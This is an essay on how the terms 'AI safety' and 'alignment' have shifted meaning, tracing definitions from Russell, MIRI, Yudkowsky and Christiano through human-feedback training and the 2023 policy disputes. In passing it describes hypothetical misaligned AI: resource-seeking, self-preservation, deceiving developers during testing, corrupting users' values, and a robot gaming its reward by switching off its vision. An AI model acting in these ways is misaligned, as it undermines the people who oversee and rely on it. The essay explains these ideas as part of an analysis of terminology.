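# How the Meanings of AI Risk Terms Change, and When Change Is Capture

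## What it means for a technical term to drift, broaden or be captured

Researchers, governments and companies all use the phrase "AI safety" but disagree about what it covers. Suppose an employer trains a program to rank job applicants using past hiring decisions that favoured men, and the program learns to mark women down. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would count this as an AI safety problem. They define AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, and discrimination is a harm. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, list biased hiring among the things that the word "safety" has stretched to cover. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) lists fairness as a separate discipline but notes that safety work often covers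 bias anyway.

All of them would presumably like the program fixed. They disagree about a word, but the word matters in practice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect who works with whom, how funders and reviewers judge research, and which experts officials listen to.

### Three communities and one word

Safety engineers work on aircraft, power stations, cars and other systems that can injure people when they fail. They list hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each is, and reduce the risk to a level that their industry and its regulators accept. Following this tradition, Fearnley and Habli define a system as safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards such as IEC 61508, which governs electronic safety systems, rest on the same idea. Health here includes severe psychological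 injury. Engineers also worry about a cockpit display so crowded that the pilot's attention lapses, but unfair treatment was at most a side issue.

Researchers on catastrophic and existential risk worry mainly about AI systems more advanced than today's. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.) Their best-known argument is that more capable systems will pursue long-range goals without supervision, and that training may give them goals their makers did not intend. Because money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, such systems would tend to gather them at people's expense. "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals intended for it, and this community often treats alignment as the central problem of AI safety. Some of its members also study large-scale misuse, such as bioterrorism.

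AI ethics researchers study bias, unfairness, loss of privacy and other harms that AI systems do to people and groups. Some use the language of harm explicitly. The guide *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) sets a "principle of discriminatory non-harm" as the minimum that fairness requires. Others distrust the word "safety". The critique *AI Safety* (2024) argues that the term does not seem to demand transparency, so structural harm could pass as "safe AI" as long as nobody can see it. Part of the field asks who holds power over whom, and by what right. These questions do not translate easily into harm reduction, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave them outside AI safety even under their own broad definition.

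### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the word "safety" appears twice as often in a laboratory's publications as it did five years ago. The increase alone doesn't show that the laboratory now means something else by the word, because at least four different things can happen to a word, and people often confuse them.

A technical term can change its meaning. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) reviews a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which the meaning of "addiction" shifted away from substances and towards behaviour such as gaming.

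The word can also become more common without changing its meaning. In those abstracts "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became more common, but only some of the concepts in the study broadened. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, therefore score a word's frequency separately from its meaning.

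The average usage of a word can shift without any individual using it differently, if a new group takes it up in a different sense. Changes in usage also don't necessarily spread from specialists to the public. Haslam and colleagues report that researchers who compared psychology abstracts with general American texts over 40 years found very few cases in which psychologists' usage changed first and the public's followed. One community's texts may therefore be weak evidence of how neighbouring communities use a word.

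Finally, an institution can change its priorities and keep the same word for them. A company's safety team might spend one year testing whether its models give biased answers and the next testing whether they help with biological weapons. The staff might define "safety" the same way in both years, even though the budget had shifted. Similarly, in the debate over psychiatry, Haslam and colleagues distinguish the broadening of diagnostic concepts from the growth in patients and services, though one may well contribute to the other.

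Semantic drift is any change over time in what people use a word to mean, whatever the cause. Broadening is drift that extends a word to new cases, and narrowing is the reverse. Baes and colleagues take their examples from the linguist Leonard Bloomfield: Middle English *dogge* named one breed and widened to all dogs, while Old English *mete* meant any food and narrowed to "meat". In strict broadening, the word keeps all its old cases. Technical terms are often messier, since a word can gain new cases and lose old ones in the same decade.

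A definition can also stay wide while the emphasis narrows. Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine a Wikipedia entry that defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. They describe such cases using a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The manifest concept is the one people think they are applying, and the operative concept is the one their classifications actually follow. Either can change without the other when a term drifts, so a researcher may say that AI safety covers all harm from AI and still leave the hiring program off every list of safety problems.

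Capture is a more serious charge. It is a change of meaning in which a group with other aims gains a term's standing or resources while the term's earlier users lose the means to say what they meant. Both conditions must hold. If newcomers win funding under the name "safety" but the earlier users can still make themselves understood, perhaps by adding an adjective, the word has broadened and the earlier users' grievance is only about money. If the earlier users lose their word but nobody gains by it, the word has become less useful but has not been captured. Each of the three communities could accuse the others of capture, and separate tests are needed to tell which accusations are justified.

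### Concept creep

The best-developed theory of how words for harm broaden comes from psychology. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) argued that psychology's concepts for the negative side of life had expanded in a consistent direction, and examined six of them: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice.

Bullying is the clearest case. In the 1970s, as Haslam and colleagues retell it, researchers used the word for intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The concept then spread to adults in workplaces, to shunning as well as intimidation, and to harassment online. Haslam calls this spread to new kinds of conduct horizontal creep. The concept also spread to milder conduct, which he calls vertical creep, so that an act could count as bullying if it happened once, if it was unintentional, or if the target was at least as powerful as the bully.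 The theory covers only expansion. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* notes that, under Haslam's definition, a concept that came to exclude its milder cases would be undergoing deflation or contraction, not creep. A complaint that "AI safety" has shrunk to extinction risk therefore needs a different theory.

Haslam treats creep as neither good nor bad in itself. A broader concept of abuse includes neglected children whom the older concept missed. But broadening a concept can also make people over-sensitive to minor harms, trivialise severe ones, and encourage people to see the world as victims and villains. There is some evidence on each side. Haslam and colleagues report that people with a broader concept of mental disorder have more favourable attitudes to seeking help, though this is a correlation. They also describe an experiment in which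 researchers led some people to adopt a broader concept of trauma, and those people were more likely to suffer lasting effects from a disturbing video.

*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports the finding closest to the dispute over AI. In five studies, 1,819 American participants saw marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, and the marginal examples made the harm seem less serious. People who fear that talk of rude chatbots will make talk of catastrophe sound trivial can cite this result. But the participants were members of the public judging how people treat each other, so we can only guess whether officials react the same way to a technical term.

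Several proposed reasons why such concepts expand involve no strategy. Societies may have become more sensitive to suffering. Severe harm may have become rarer, so that people extend old words to the lesser harms that remain, as when "racism" came to include subtler prejudice while violent bigotry declined. Or something new may appear that needs a name, as cyberbullying did with the internet. This last reason matters a good deal for AI, because it can widen what a word covers without changing its definition. If "safe" always meant "free from unacceptable harm", and a new machine does a new kind of unacceptable harm, then being safe now includes being free from that harm too, under the same definition.

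Other drivers are deliberate. Baes and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "opprobrium entrepreneurs", people who stretch a harm concept on purpose, and Fearnley and Habli mention political actors who broaden a concept to make an issue look more serious. Haslam thought that creep partly reflected a liberal moral agenda, though that is probably too simple as a general rule. *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* (Harper, Purser and Baguley, 2023) compared how broadly people of different politics define various concepts and found a rough symmetry, with some exceptions, once topics such as terrorism, sexual deviance and personal responsibility were included.

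Of the drivers of change in a term's meaning, deliberate broadening most resembles capture, but either can happen without the other. A campaigner may openly broaden a term while its earlier users can still say what they meant by it. A term can also be captured without any coordination, through the wording of many separate funding applications.

### Why every claim of drift needs a baseline

Saying that a word has drifted means comparing a later meaning with an earlier one, the baseline. Anyone who makes the claim has to say whose usage the baseline records, at what date, and whether it comes from definitions or from practice. "AI safety" has at least three possible baselines. Under two of them, the hiring program is a later addition, while the third covers it from the start. Those two differ on human extinction.

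| Baseline | A biased hiring program | Human extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to health, property and the environment | A later addition | A later addition, according to Fearnley and Habli |
| Catastrophe from advanced AI | A later addition | The original subject |
| Any harm from AI systems | Covered from the start | Covered from the start, but only as one harm among many |

Someone who starts from the middle row will see ethics researchers taking over a word that belonged to others, while someone who starts from the bottom row will think catastrophe researchers have claimed part of a shared field for themselves. Both can reach these conclusions without examining any texts from the years in between, because the choice of starting point determines who counts as a newcomer.

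None of the three baselines is secure. Fearnley and Habli choose the engineers' definition because AI safety research borrows from safety engineering, because industrial standards use it, and for what they call the pragmatic reason that it is clear. But its clarity is no evidence that AI researchers ever used the word that way, and they acknowledge that they are tracking a move from safety in general to AI safety as well as a change over time. Even the table's top right-hand cell is open to argument, since death is the oldest concern of safety engineering and extinction could count as death on a larger scale.

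Harding and Kirk-Giannini state that defining AI safety by the catastrophic baseline is as old as the phrase itself. They cite a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation influential in the field's development, which warns of AI systems whose incentives "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". This shows what worried one important group, but not that others used the phrase in the same sense. They also quote an influential 2016 research agenda, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, that was about harmful behaviour from badly designed real-world systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the widest baseline as the best meaning for the term to have, so anyone who uses it as history is treating a proposal as evidence of how the term was used.

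Psychiatry offers a better way to check whether definitions have broadened. Critics had complained for years that each edition of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, loosened its criteria and turned more people into patients. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions, from 1980 to 2013. It found no general loosening, although certain diagnoses, among them autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had widened. The critics were right about some diagnoses but wrong about the overall trend, which only a comparison using the same people and a fixed baseline could show. "AI safety" never had a manual with numbered criteria, so its historians have to work with less direct evidence.

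### What each kind of evidence can show

Published definitions and disputes show what people said a term meant, and when. They are the best source for a baseline but a poor guide to how people usually use the term, since the concept people state (the manifest concept) can differ from the one they apply in practice (the operative concept). The names of public bodies show which word a government wanted to use publicly. A body's name and its work can change independently, so a renaming needs to be checked against budgets and tasks.

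Word counts measure only how often a term appears, though readers can use a sudden rise or fall to decide where to look. Measures of meaning compare the words and sentences around a term in different years. They can detect a shift in the term's contexts, but they cannot determine whether speakers changed the concept or just had new events to talk about, or what their motives were.

The best way to identify the operative concept of "safety" is to classify the contents of papers that carry the label. Co-authorship records also show who works with whom, and so whether the communities are mixing or one is displacing another. But the results depend on the categories used to classify the papers, and choosing those categories again means choosing a baseline.

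Showing that a term has been captured takes both philosophical argument and evidence of what happened. Argument can establish which meaning would serve people best and whether the word's earlier users have lost anything they had a claim to, but it can't establish how the word's use changed or what followed. There must also be evidence that somebody gained from the change and that the earlier users can no longer make themselves understood, so a rise in the word's frequency is not enough to prove capture.

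## How "alignment" changed in the texts that defined it

"Alignment" became a term of art in AI research at the end of 2014. By spring 2018, researchers worried about advanced AI were using it in at least four senses, and they later disagreed about which sense came first. Most of them published their definitions, so the word's early history is quite well documented.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credits the phrase "value alignment problem" to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. The word "alignment" is often credited to Yudkowsky or someone in his circle. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, also credits them, citing an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, but the AI sense is older than that. The post adds that sociologists used the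 word in an almost exactly parallel way in 1976, when Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote about "aligning actions".

### Russell and MIRI in 2014

Russell set out the problem in a comment on Edge, a website where scientists publish short essays. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported on it on 8 December 2014 in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reproduced the main passage. A designer gives a machine a utility function, which scores possible outcomes, and the machine looks for actions with the highest expected score. As FHI quotes him, Russell worried that this function may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", which are hard to pin down.

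Russell gave a mathematical reason why a small mismatch can matter a great deal. Suppose the outcome has *n* variables and the machine's objective depends on only *k* of them. The machine will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extremes if doing so improves its objective even slightly. If a car's only objective is to minimise travel time, for instance, it gives no weight to its passenger's comfort or to pedestrians. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He also made the familiar argument that any sufficiently capable system would try to preserve itself and acquire resources.

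That argument concerns catastrophe, but Russell did not limit the word to catastrophe. In the passage that FHI reproduced, he said that "relatively unintelligent AI systems" would need value alignment too if they were to work among people. In a longer essay on Edge he mentioned possible "species-ending problems" and then gave what he called a much more immediate reason for the research, which was that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. One method he suggested was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. (It isn't supposed to start wanting coffee itself.)

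So the earliest of these definitions covers ordinary machines as well as superintelligent ones. It would also cover the hiring program that learned to mark women down, since its objective leaves out something people care about. Russell doesn't mention discrimination, though. He says human values show "regional variations", and he treats disagreement about values mainly as a difficulty for the learning method.

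MIRI published its own definition about two weeks after the Cambridge report. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned" to describe a "smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals". They split the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring the agent helps its programmers correct its design, since the first version will contain mistakes.

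This definition is narrower than Russell's in one respect, because it applies only to machines smarter than people. The hiring program could not be aligned in this sense, however fairly it behaved. The definition also requires the goals themselves to be beneficial, so a superintelligence that obeyed a tyrant would not count as aligned. MIRI soon dropped the restriction to superhuman systems from its titles. In July 2016 it renamed the paper to distinguish it from a second research agenda, "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems".

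According to one account from MIRI's side, the institute had coordinated with Russell to introduce the word "alignment". It had previously used "Friendly AI" but wanted a more neutral term, because "friendly" made the problem sound like one of giving a machine kind intentions. According to the same account, the two sides agreed on the word but never properly settled what it meant.

### A very broad definition and a narrow one

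Yudkowsky (2015) gave the broadest definition in *AI alignment*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital dated March 2015 and last updated in January 2017. He defined the subject as how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He chose "alignment" to suggest pointing a rocket in the right direction after building it. He preferred it to "control problem", which he thought sounded as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and its makers had to wrestle with it, and to "AI safety", which suggested an optional extra. He argued that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because a bridge that falls down is simply a bad bridge.

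Yudkowsky's definition of alignment extends beyond a machine's goals, the focus the rocket image suggests, to anything that affects whether the outcome is good. He explicitly included the debate about how quickly an AI's abilities might grow. He also described "good" as a placeholder for ideas still under debate, so the definition makes good outcomes the aim without settling what they are. In February 2025, the community website LessWrong still carried the same wording from Yudkowsky in its entry on the term.

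Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human judgements, wanted a word for a much narrower problem. He had been writing about "AI control", after the "control problem" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used the principal-agent problem from economics, which arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims may differ. A sponsor who pays engineers to build an AI has this problem with the engineers, and the people who build the AI have it with the machine. In 2017, in an email discussion he started among about a dozen people, Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested using "alignment" for Bostrom's control problem. He later clarified that he meant the problem between people and the machine. Christiano agreed and changed the name of his blog.

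In April 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition covers the AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. Suppose an assistant believes that its operator likes apples and buys some, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake, but it is still aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted.

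Christiano also left out the question of which goals are right, except that an aligned AI would try to help its operator work this out. He excluded security measures such as confining an AI to an isolated computer, which might stop a badly motivated AI from doing damage but don't change what it is trying to do. People later called his version "intent alignment".

Two recruiting systems show how far apart the definitions are. The simple program from the earlier example learned its bias by accident. The second, a hypothetical and much more powerful AI, favours men because its employer wants to hire men.

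| Definition | What an aligned system does | The simple hiring program | The powerful AI that obeys a sexist employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, in 2014 | Pursues an objective that matches human values | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| MIRI, in 2014 | Reliably pursues beneficial goals, and is smarter than people | Outside the definition | Not aligned |
| Yudkowsky, in 2015 | Produces good outcomes when someone runs it, and is highly advanced | Outside the definition | A failure of alignment |
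| Christiano, in 2018 | Tries to do what its operator wants | Hard to judge, since the program barely has intentions | Aligned |

The last column assumes that sex discrimination is a bad outcome and contrary to human values. Most people would accept that, but it isn't part of any of the definitions. Christiano could say that the obedient AI has a fault other than misalignment, and he never claimed that alignment was enough to make an AI good. But a company that used "aligned" in Christiano's sense would badly mislead someone who read it in Russell's.

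### The argument about which sense came first

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, objected to Christiano's definition soon after it appeared. He thought MIRI had used "alignment" in a broad sense first and that its usage should have priority. MIRI's older word "Friendliness" had included working out what people's values really are, and Dai saw "alignment" as a direct replacement for it. He also had a practical worry that if the narrow problem was called alignment and described as the urgent one, problems outside it would look less important. His main example was an AI that sincerely tries to help but corrupts its users' values, perhaps by producing moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

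Christiano replied that MIRI's 2014 definition was basically the same as his own, and that nearly all the work researchers called alignment fitted the narrower sense. He pointed out that a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky was about pointing AIs in an intended direction, which again concerns goals. He conceded part of Dai's practical point, agreeing that it was bad to use a definition to rank research problems implicitly. He regretted having justified his own definition partly by saying that the excluded problems were less urgent.

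When the two returned to the question some years later, Dai cited more evidence. This included the 2015 Arbital page and a 2017 document in which Christiano himself had defined AI alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". It also included a 2017 announcement by Vladimir Slepnev that counted strategic research on social, economic and political issues as part of the subject. Christiano had thought the Arbital page came after his own usage, but accepted that it came first when he realised he had misread the date. He still agreed only that some people had used the word broadly, and denied that it had clearly had a broad meaning.

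Dai is right that a broad definition was in print before Christiano's narrow one. Earlier versions of the Arbital page, from when Yudkowsky also still called the subject "value alignment theory", already defined it by good outcomes in the world. Christiano has a reasonable case about what researchers were working on. His reading of the 2014 definition is less convincing, because a machine that tries to do what its operator wants would not be pursuing "beneficial goals" if the operator's goals were harmful. His own usage had also changed. He acknowledged in 2018 that he had once used "the alignment problem" to mean building systems that share human values, including the work of clarifying those values.

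Neither of them could point to an original meaning that everybody had shared. That matters to the claim that companies or ethics researchers later took the word away from the people worried about extinction. Christiano has rejected that claim outright. He says that alignment never meant simply "AI doesn't kill everyone", and that this was not a case of one community using a term clearly until another co-opted it. In his view, the community had always defined its terms badly and smuggled disputed claims into its definitions. He was particularly critical of Yudkowsky's definition of alignment by good outcomes, which he said has to include research on AI ethics, and even research that makes AI more capable, if it helps bring those outcomes about. He argued that people who adopt such a definition can't complain about linguistic drift.

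His opponent in that exchange conceded that "alignment" had probably never referred exclusively to existential risk, but said that discussions of alignment on LessWrong had usually been about it, and that the "harm" in Bostrom's control problem plainly did not include things like gender bias. This is a claim about the operative concept, the one people follow when they classify things, and published definitions can't refute it. A small group may well have written broad definitions while nearly always thinking of extinction.

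### How human feedback made "aligned" a property of products

Until about 2020, this argument was about machines that mostly did not exist. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model trained to predict the next piece of text in material from the internet. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on existential risk, describes how GPT-3 could do many useful things but did not reliably follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user might type a short list of fruits with their translations and leave the last one blank, and the model would fill in "pomme" because that was the likely continuation. The model could already translate the word, but its makers had to train it to do so when asked.

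The method that became standard was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first write examples of good answers, and engineers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Engineers use these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer *y* to a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). They usually fit the scores so that

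P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance is one half, and it rises towards certainty as A's lead grows. Finally, the engineers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty that stops it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

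This kind of training gave "aligned" a practical meaning that no earlier definition had provided. A company could train a model, compare it with the untrained version and report that people preferred the trained one. Krueger writes that technical problems other researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI almost overnight.

Companies' criteria for alignment also covered subjects that ethics researchers had been studying for years. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described an aligned assistant as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Harmlessness included both refusing to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb, and not being offensive or discriminatory. By this definition, a model that helped with a weapon or insulted women had failed at alignment, and researchers could use the same training method and similar tests for both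 failures.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, by Long Ouyang and colleagues, followed in 2022. They trained versions of GPT-3 on human feedback, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Their evaluation of alignment included tests for toxic language and social bias. Toxic output fell somewhat, but bias did not improve. The paper acknowledged that the model had mostly learned the preferences of the hired raters and OpenAI's own researchers, and it did not present these as human values in general.

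The published record doesn't strongly support the view that the arrival of bias was a takeover by ethics researchers. The companies set these criteria, and a public chatbot that insults its customers is a commercial problem regardless of anyone's views on AI ethics. Krueger's companion post, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, also reports that racial and gender bias were major targets of early alignment and safety work on language models. Russell's definition could already include such harms, but they were new to alignment research in practice because earlier researchers had no chatbots to test.

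By 2023 "alignment" had so many uses that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues compared it to an "empty signifier", political theorists' term for a word that people with different aims can all support because its meaning is so open, such as "freedom" or "the people". Kirk and colleagues wanted researchers to state which aspects of a model's behaviour they were trying to change, how they defined those aspects, and who had chosen the definitions, but did not propose a single correct meaning of the word. Researchers who had reduced offensive language, as rated by forty contractors, would then have to say so instead of reporting only that their model was more aligned.

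Their diagnosis fits the term's early history as well as its commercial history. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that "good" was a placeholder, deliberately leaving the most contested part of his definition unspecified. Companies specified it using criteria they could measure.

### Krueger's complaint and the case against it

Krueger thinks the word "alignment" now makes AI look safer than it is. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he wrote that "AI alignment" was more specific to existential risk than "AI safety". About five years later, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger says the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. One thesis and one conversation are weak evidence of how a whole field uses these terms, but they suggest that the two had swapped associations for at least some researchers.

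His main objection, in the second post, is that machine-learning researchers began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want, when it had earlier meant getting them to *want* to do what people want. A model can fail to do something because it doesn't know how, which isn't evidence about its aims. It can also behave well for reasons that won't hold in new circumstances. Some people in the discussion complained that companies had stretched the word further, to cover training that simply made a model more knowledgeable.

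Krueger then lists several confusions that follow. When a company calls its model aligned, it usually means that its own staff think the model is aligned. Verifying this is a separate problem, which he calls the assurance problem and thinks may be much harder than alignment itself. The adjective also hides differences of degree. Every current model misbehaves sometimes, and nobody knows how much alignment is enough. A tool that does as it is told needs less alignment than an agent that acts on its own for months, because a slight difference in values might be harmless in a translation app but disastrous in a system that people can no longer switch off. Methods that work now may also fail on more intelligent systems, which could behave well during testing to deceive their developers.

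Krueger's last objection applies even if the technical problem is solved. An AI could faithfully serve a company that cares only about profit, or a small group planning a coup. Krueger says that researchers who equate "solving alignment" with preventing catastrophe assume these dangers won't arise. He believes that all the confusions he lists make the situation seem better than it is. He supports this claim with an analysis of meanings but does not count how often readers or officials are misled.

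A good reply to the historical part of his complaint is that training present models to follow intentions is the original problem in an early form. Christiano has defended something close to this. He says that teaching a model to understand an instruction improves its capability, while training it to comply with an instruction it already understands is alignment. By this test the GPT-3 example counts as alignment, because the model could already translate "apple". Krueger's own account of GPT-3 supports the reply up to this point, as does Russell's insistence in 2014 that even fairly unintelligent machines would need value alignment.

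One of Christiano's critics disagreed and classed all such work on GPT as capability research. That seems too strong, since it would mean that nothing we learn about how present models respond to training could be evidence about alignment. But this argument only justifies using the word "alignment" for work on present models. It doesn't show that success with them will carry over to much more capable ones, so Krueger's warnings about assurance and scale still apply. A small improvement in alignment might even increase danger if it mainly makes AI more useful and so raises demand for it.

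People who want to be precise can say "intent alignment" for the machine's motives, "outcome alignment" for good results, or "existential safety" for the prevention of extinction. Some have adopted the half-joking "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is hard to confuse with work on making chatbots polite. One writer proposed "aimability" for making an AI follow its operator's intentions and "goalcraft" for choosing its goals, after informal Twitter polls in which respondents split roughly evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. The respondents were self-selected, so the split may not hold more widely.

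A new term may not stay precise for long either. Krueger says researchers popularised "existential safety" because "AI safety" had become too diluted to identify them. In the discussion about replacing "alignment", one participant expected even "catastrophic risk" to weaken in the same way, until people used it for accidents that kill a few dozen.

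## Published disputes over what "AI safety" covers

Researchers argued about "alignment" mostly among themselves. The argument about "AI safety" began in some of the same circles, but by the end of 2023 British officials and the American vice-president had joined it. People who worry about extinction, people who study bias, and safety engineers have all complained that someone else moved the term away from its proper meaning.

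### Accidents and an office-cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda that many later writers treat as a starting point, was about accidents. It defined these as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results when people design a real system badly, and noted that people often called preventing them "AI safety" in public discussions. It illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

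A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way and its objective doesn't mention vases. If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. It might throw away somebody's phone, because checking with people about every object would take too long. While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Or it might carry habits that were harmless in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

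None of this requires a machine smarter than people. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise. They also set aside fairness, privacy and security, saying they strongly supported such work but were writing about another class of problem. So they left the concerns of both later rival camps at the edges of their agenda, treating ethics research as a neighbouring subject and preferring not to use extinction as an example.

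But their definition of an accident covered more than the problems they chose. They also described an accident, very broadly, as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The hiring program that marks women down fits this description, provided the employer only wanted good staff.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the agenda's five problems to one real case each and looked for what the framework missed. The framework sorts accidents by the stage of technical design at which something went wrong, so it has no obvious place for a mistake made outside the design process, such as a manager treating a program's rough score as a final decision.

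### "Safety" as a euphemism

Some of the people involved say the modest scope helped them. David Krueger, who thinks "alignment" now makes AI look safer than it is, recalls that people worried about extinction took up "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they were trying to make their concern respectable by widening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he cites the 2016 agenda as an example.

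Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, had given a similar account in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He said that people concerned about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because before 2018 computer scientists had found it hard to discuss bad outcomes of any kind, but he said it was causing confusion by 2020. He had often heard people say that the navigation of self-driving cars was "not really AI safety", which makes sense only to someone who already knows that "safety" is supposed to mean preventing extinction.

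Neither man quotes a plan or a letter, and Amodei and colleagues gave precision, not respectability, as their reason for avoiding extreme scenarios. Still, the two men's recollections agree, and both are awkward for their own side. They describe a term that sounded broad but was used narrowly, which suited its users as long as outsiders didn't take the broad meaning at face value.

The replacement term, "existential safety", was in print by 2020. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) has a short section on "safety versus existential safety". Critch and Krueger argued that the AI systems of the time posed no existential risk, and that a method that stopped cars crashing might help with more powerful systems later, or might fail on them and leave people with a false sense of security. They wrote that fairness and accountability were "not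 often considered AI safety problems", because many such problems don't directly threaten anyone's body or property. But they expected that ethical failures could become existential safety problems once AI affected the whole world.

This gave ethics an odd position, outside "safety" but potentially inside "existential safety". The passage is also useful evidence of how people used the terms, because it was written three years before the public quarrel, when its authors had little reason to exaggerate the gap between the two subjects. But they belonged to the existential-risk community, so they may have been reporting only how the people around them talked.

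The term "AI existential safety" made some distinctions easier. Krueger recalls that his fellow research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. But the term's definition soon broadened. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch wanted "existential" to refer only to the survival of the human species, because computer scientists disliked anything vague. By November 2020 he had extended it to risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers any catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. A dictatorship that ruled the world forever without killing everyone would not meet the first definition but would probably meet the other two. Historians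 have also begun to apply the term to earlier work. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter, dates formal work on "AI existential safety" to the 2000s, when MIRI still called its subject "Friendly AI".

### The disputes of 2023

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, governments turned to the field of "AI safety" for advice, and what the phrase covered began to affect how public money was spent. By July 2023, Britain had recently put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models and was planning a summit. That month, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) in the journal *Science*. They called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with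 the people and institutions around it. They argued that making advanced AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a more specific request that year, asking the British government to adopt an "expansive" definition of AI safety. Fearnley and Habli report that it sorted the harms into four types. Accidents included self-driving car crashes and discriminatory hiring algorithms, which the loose definition of 2016 would also have allowed to count as accidents. Misuse included spreading misinformation. Structural harms included the erosion of democratic institutions, and upstream harms included poor working conditions for the people who help produce AI systems.

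The institute's request for an expansive definition also suggests that it feared a narrow one. In the event, the discussion paper for the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms included bias, unfairness and disruption to labour markets.

The summit's final declaration went further. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for ethics and AI, complained that it stretched safety beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". His objection shows that the two camps don't divide neatly over the word, since an ethicist can think that human rights matter enormously and still not want to call them safety.

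On 1 November Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, gave a speech timed to coincide with the summit. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) quotes her call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to those facing individuals and vulnerable groups. She also applied the word "existential" to harm to one person. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes her asking, of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

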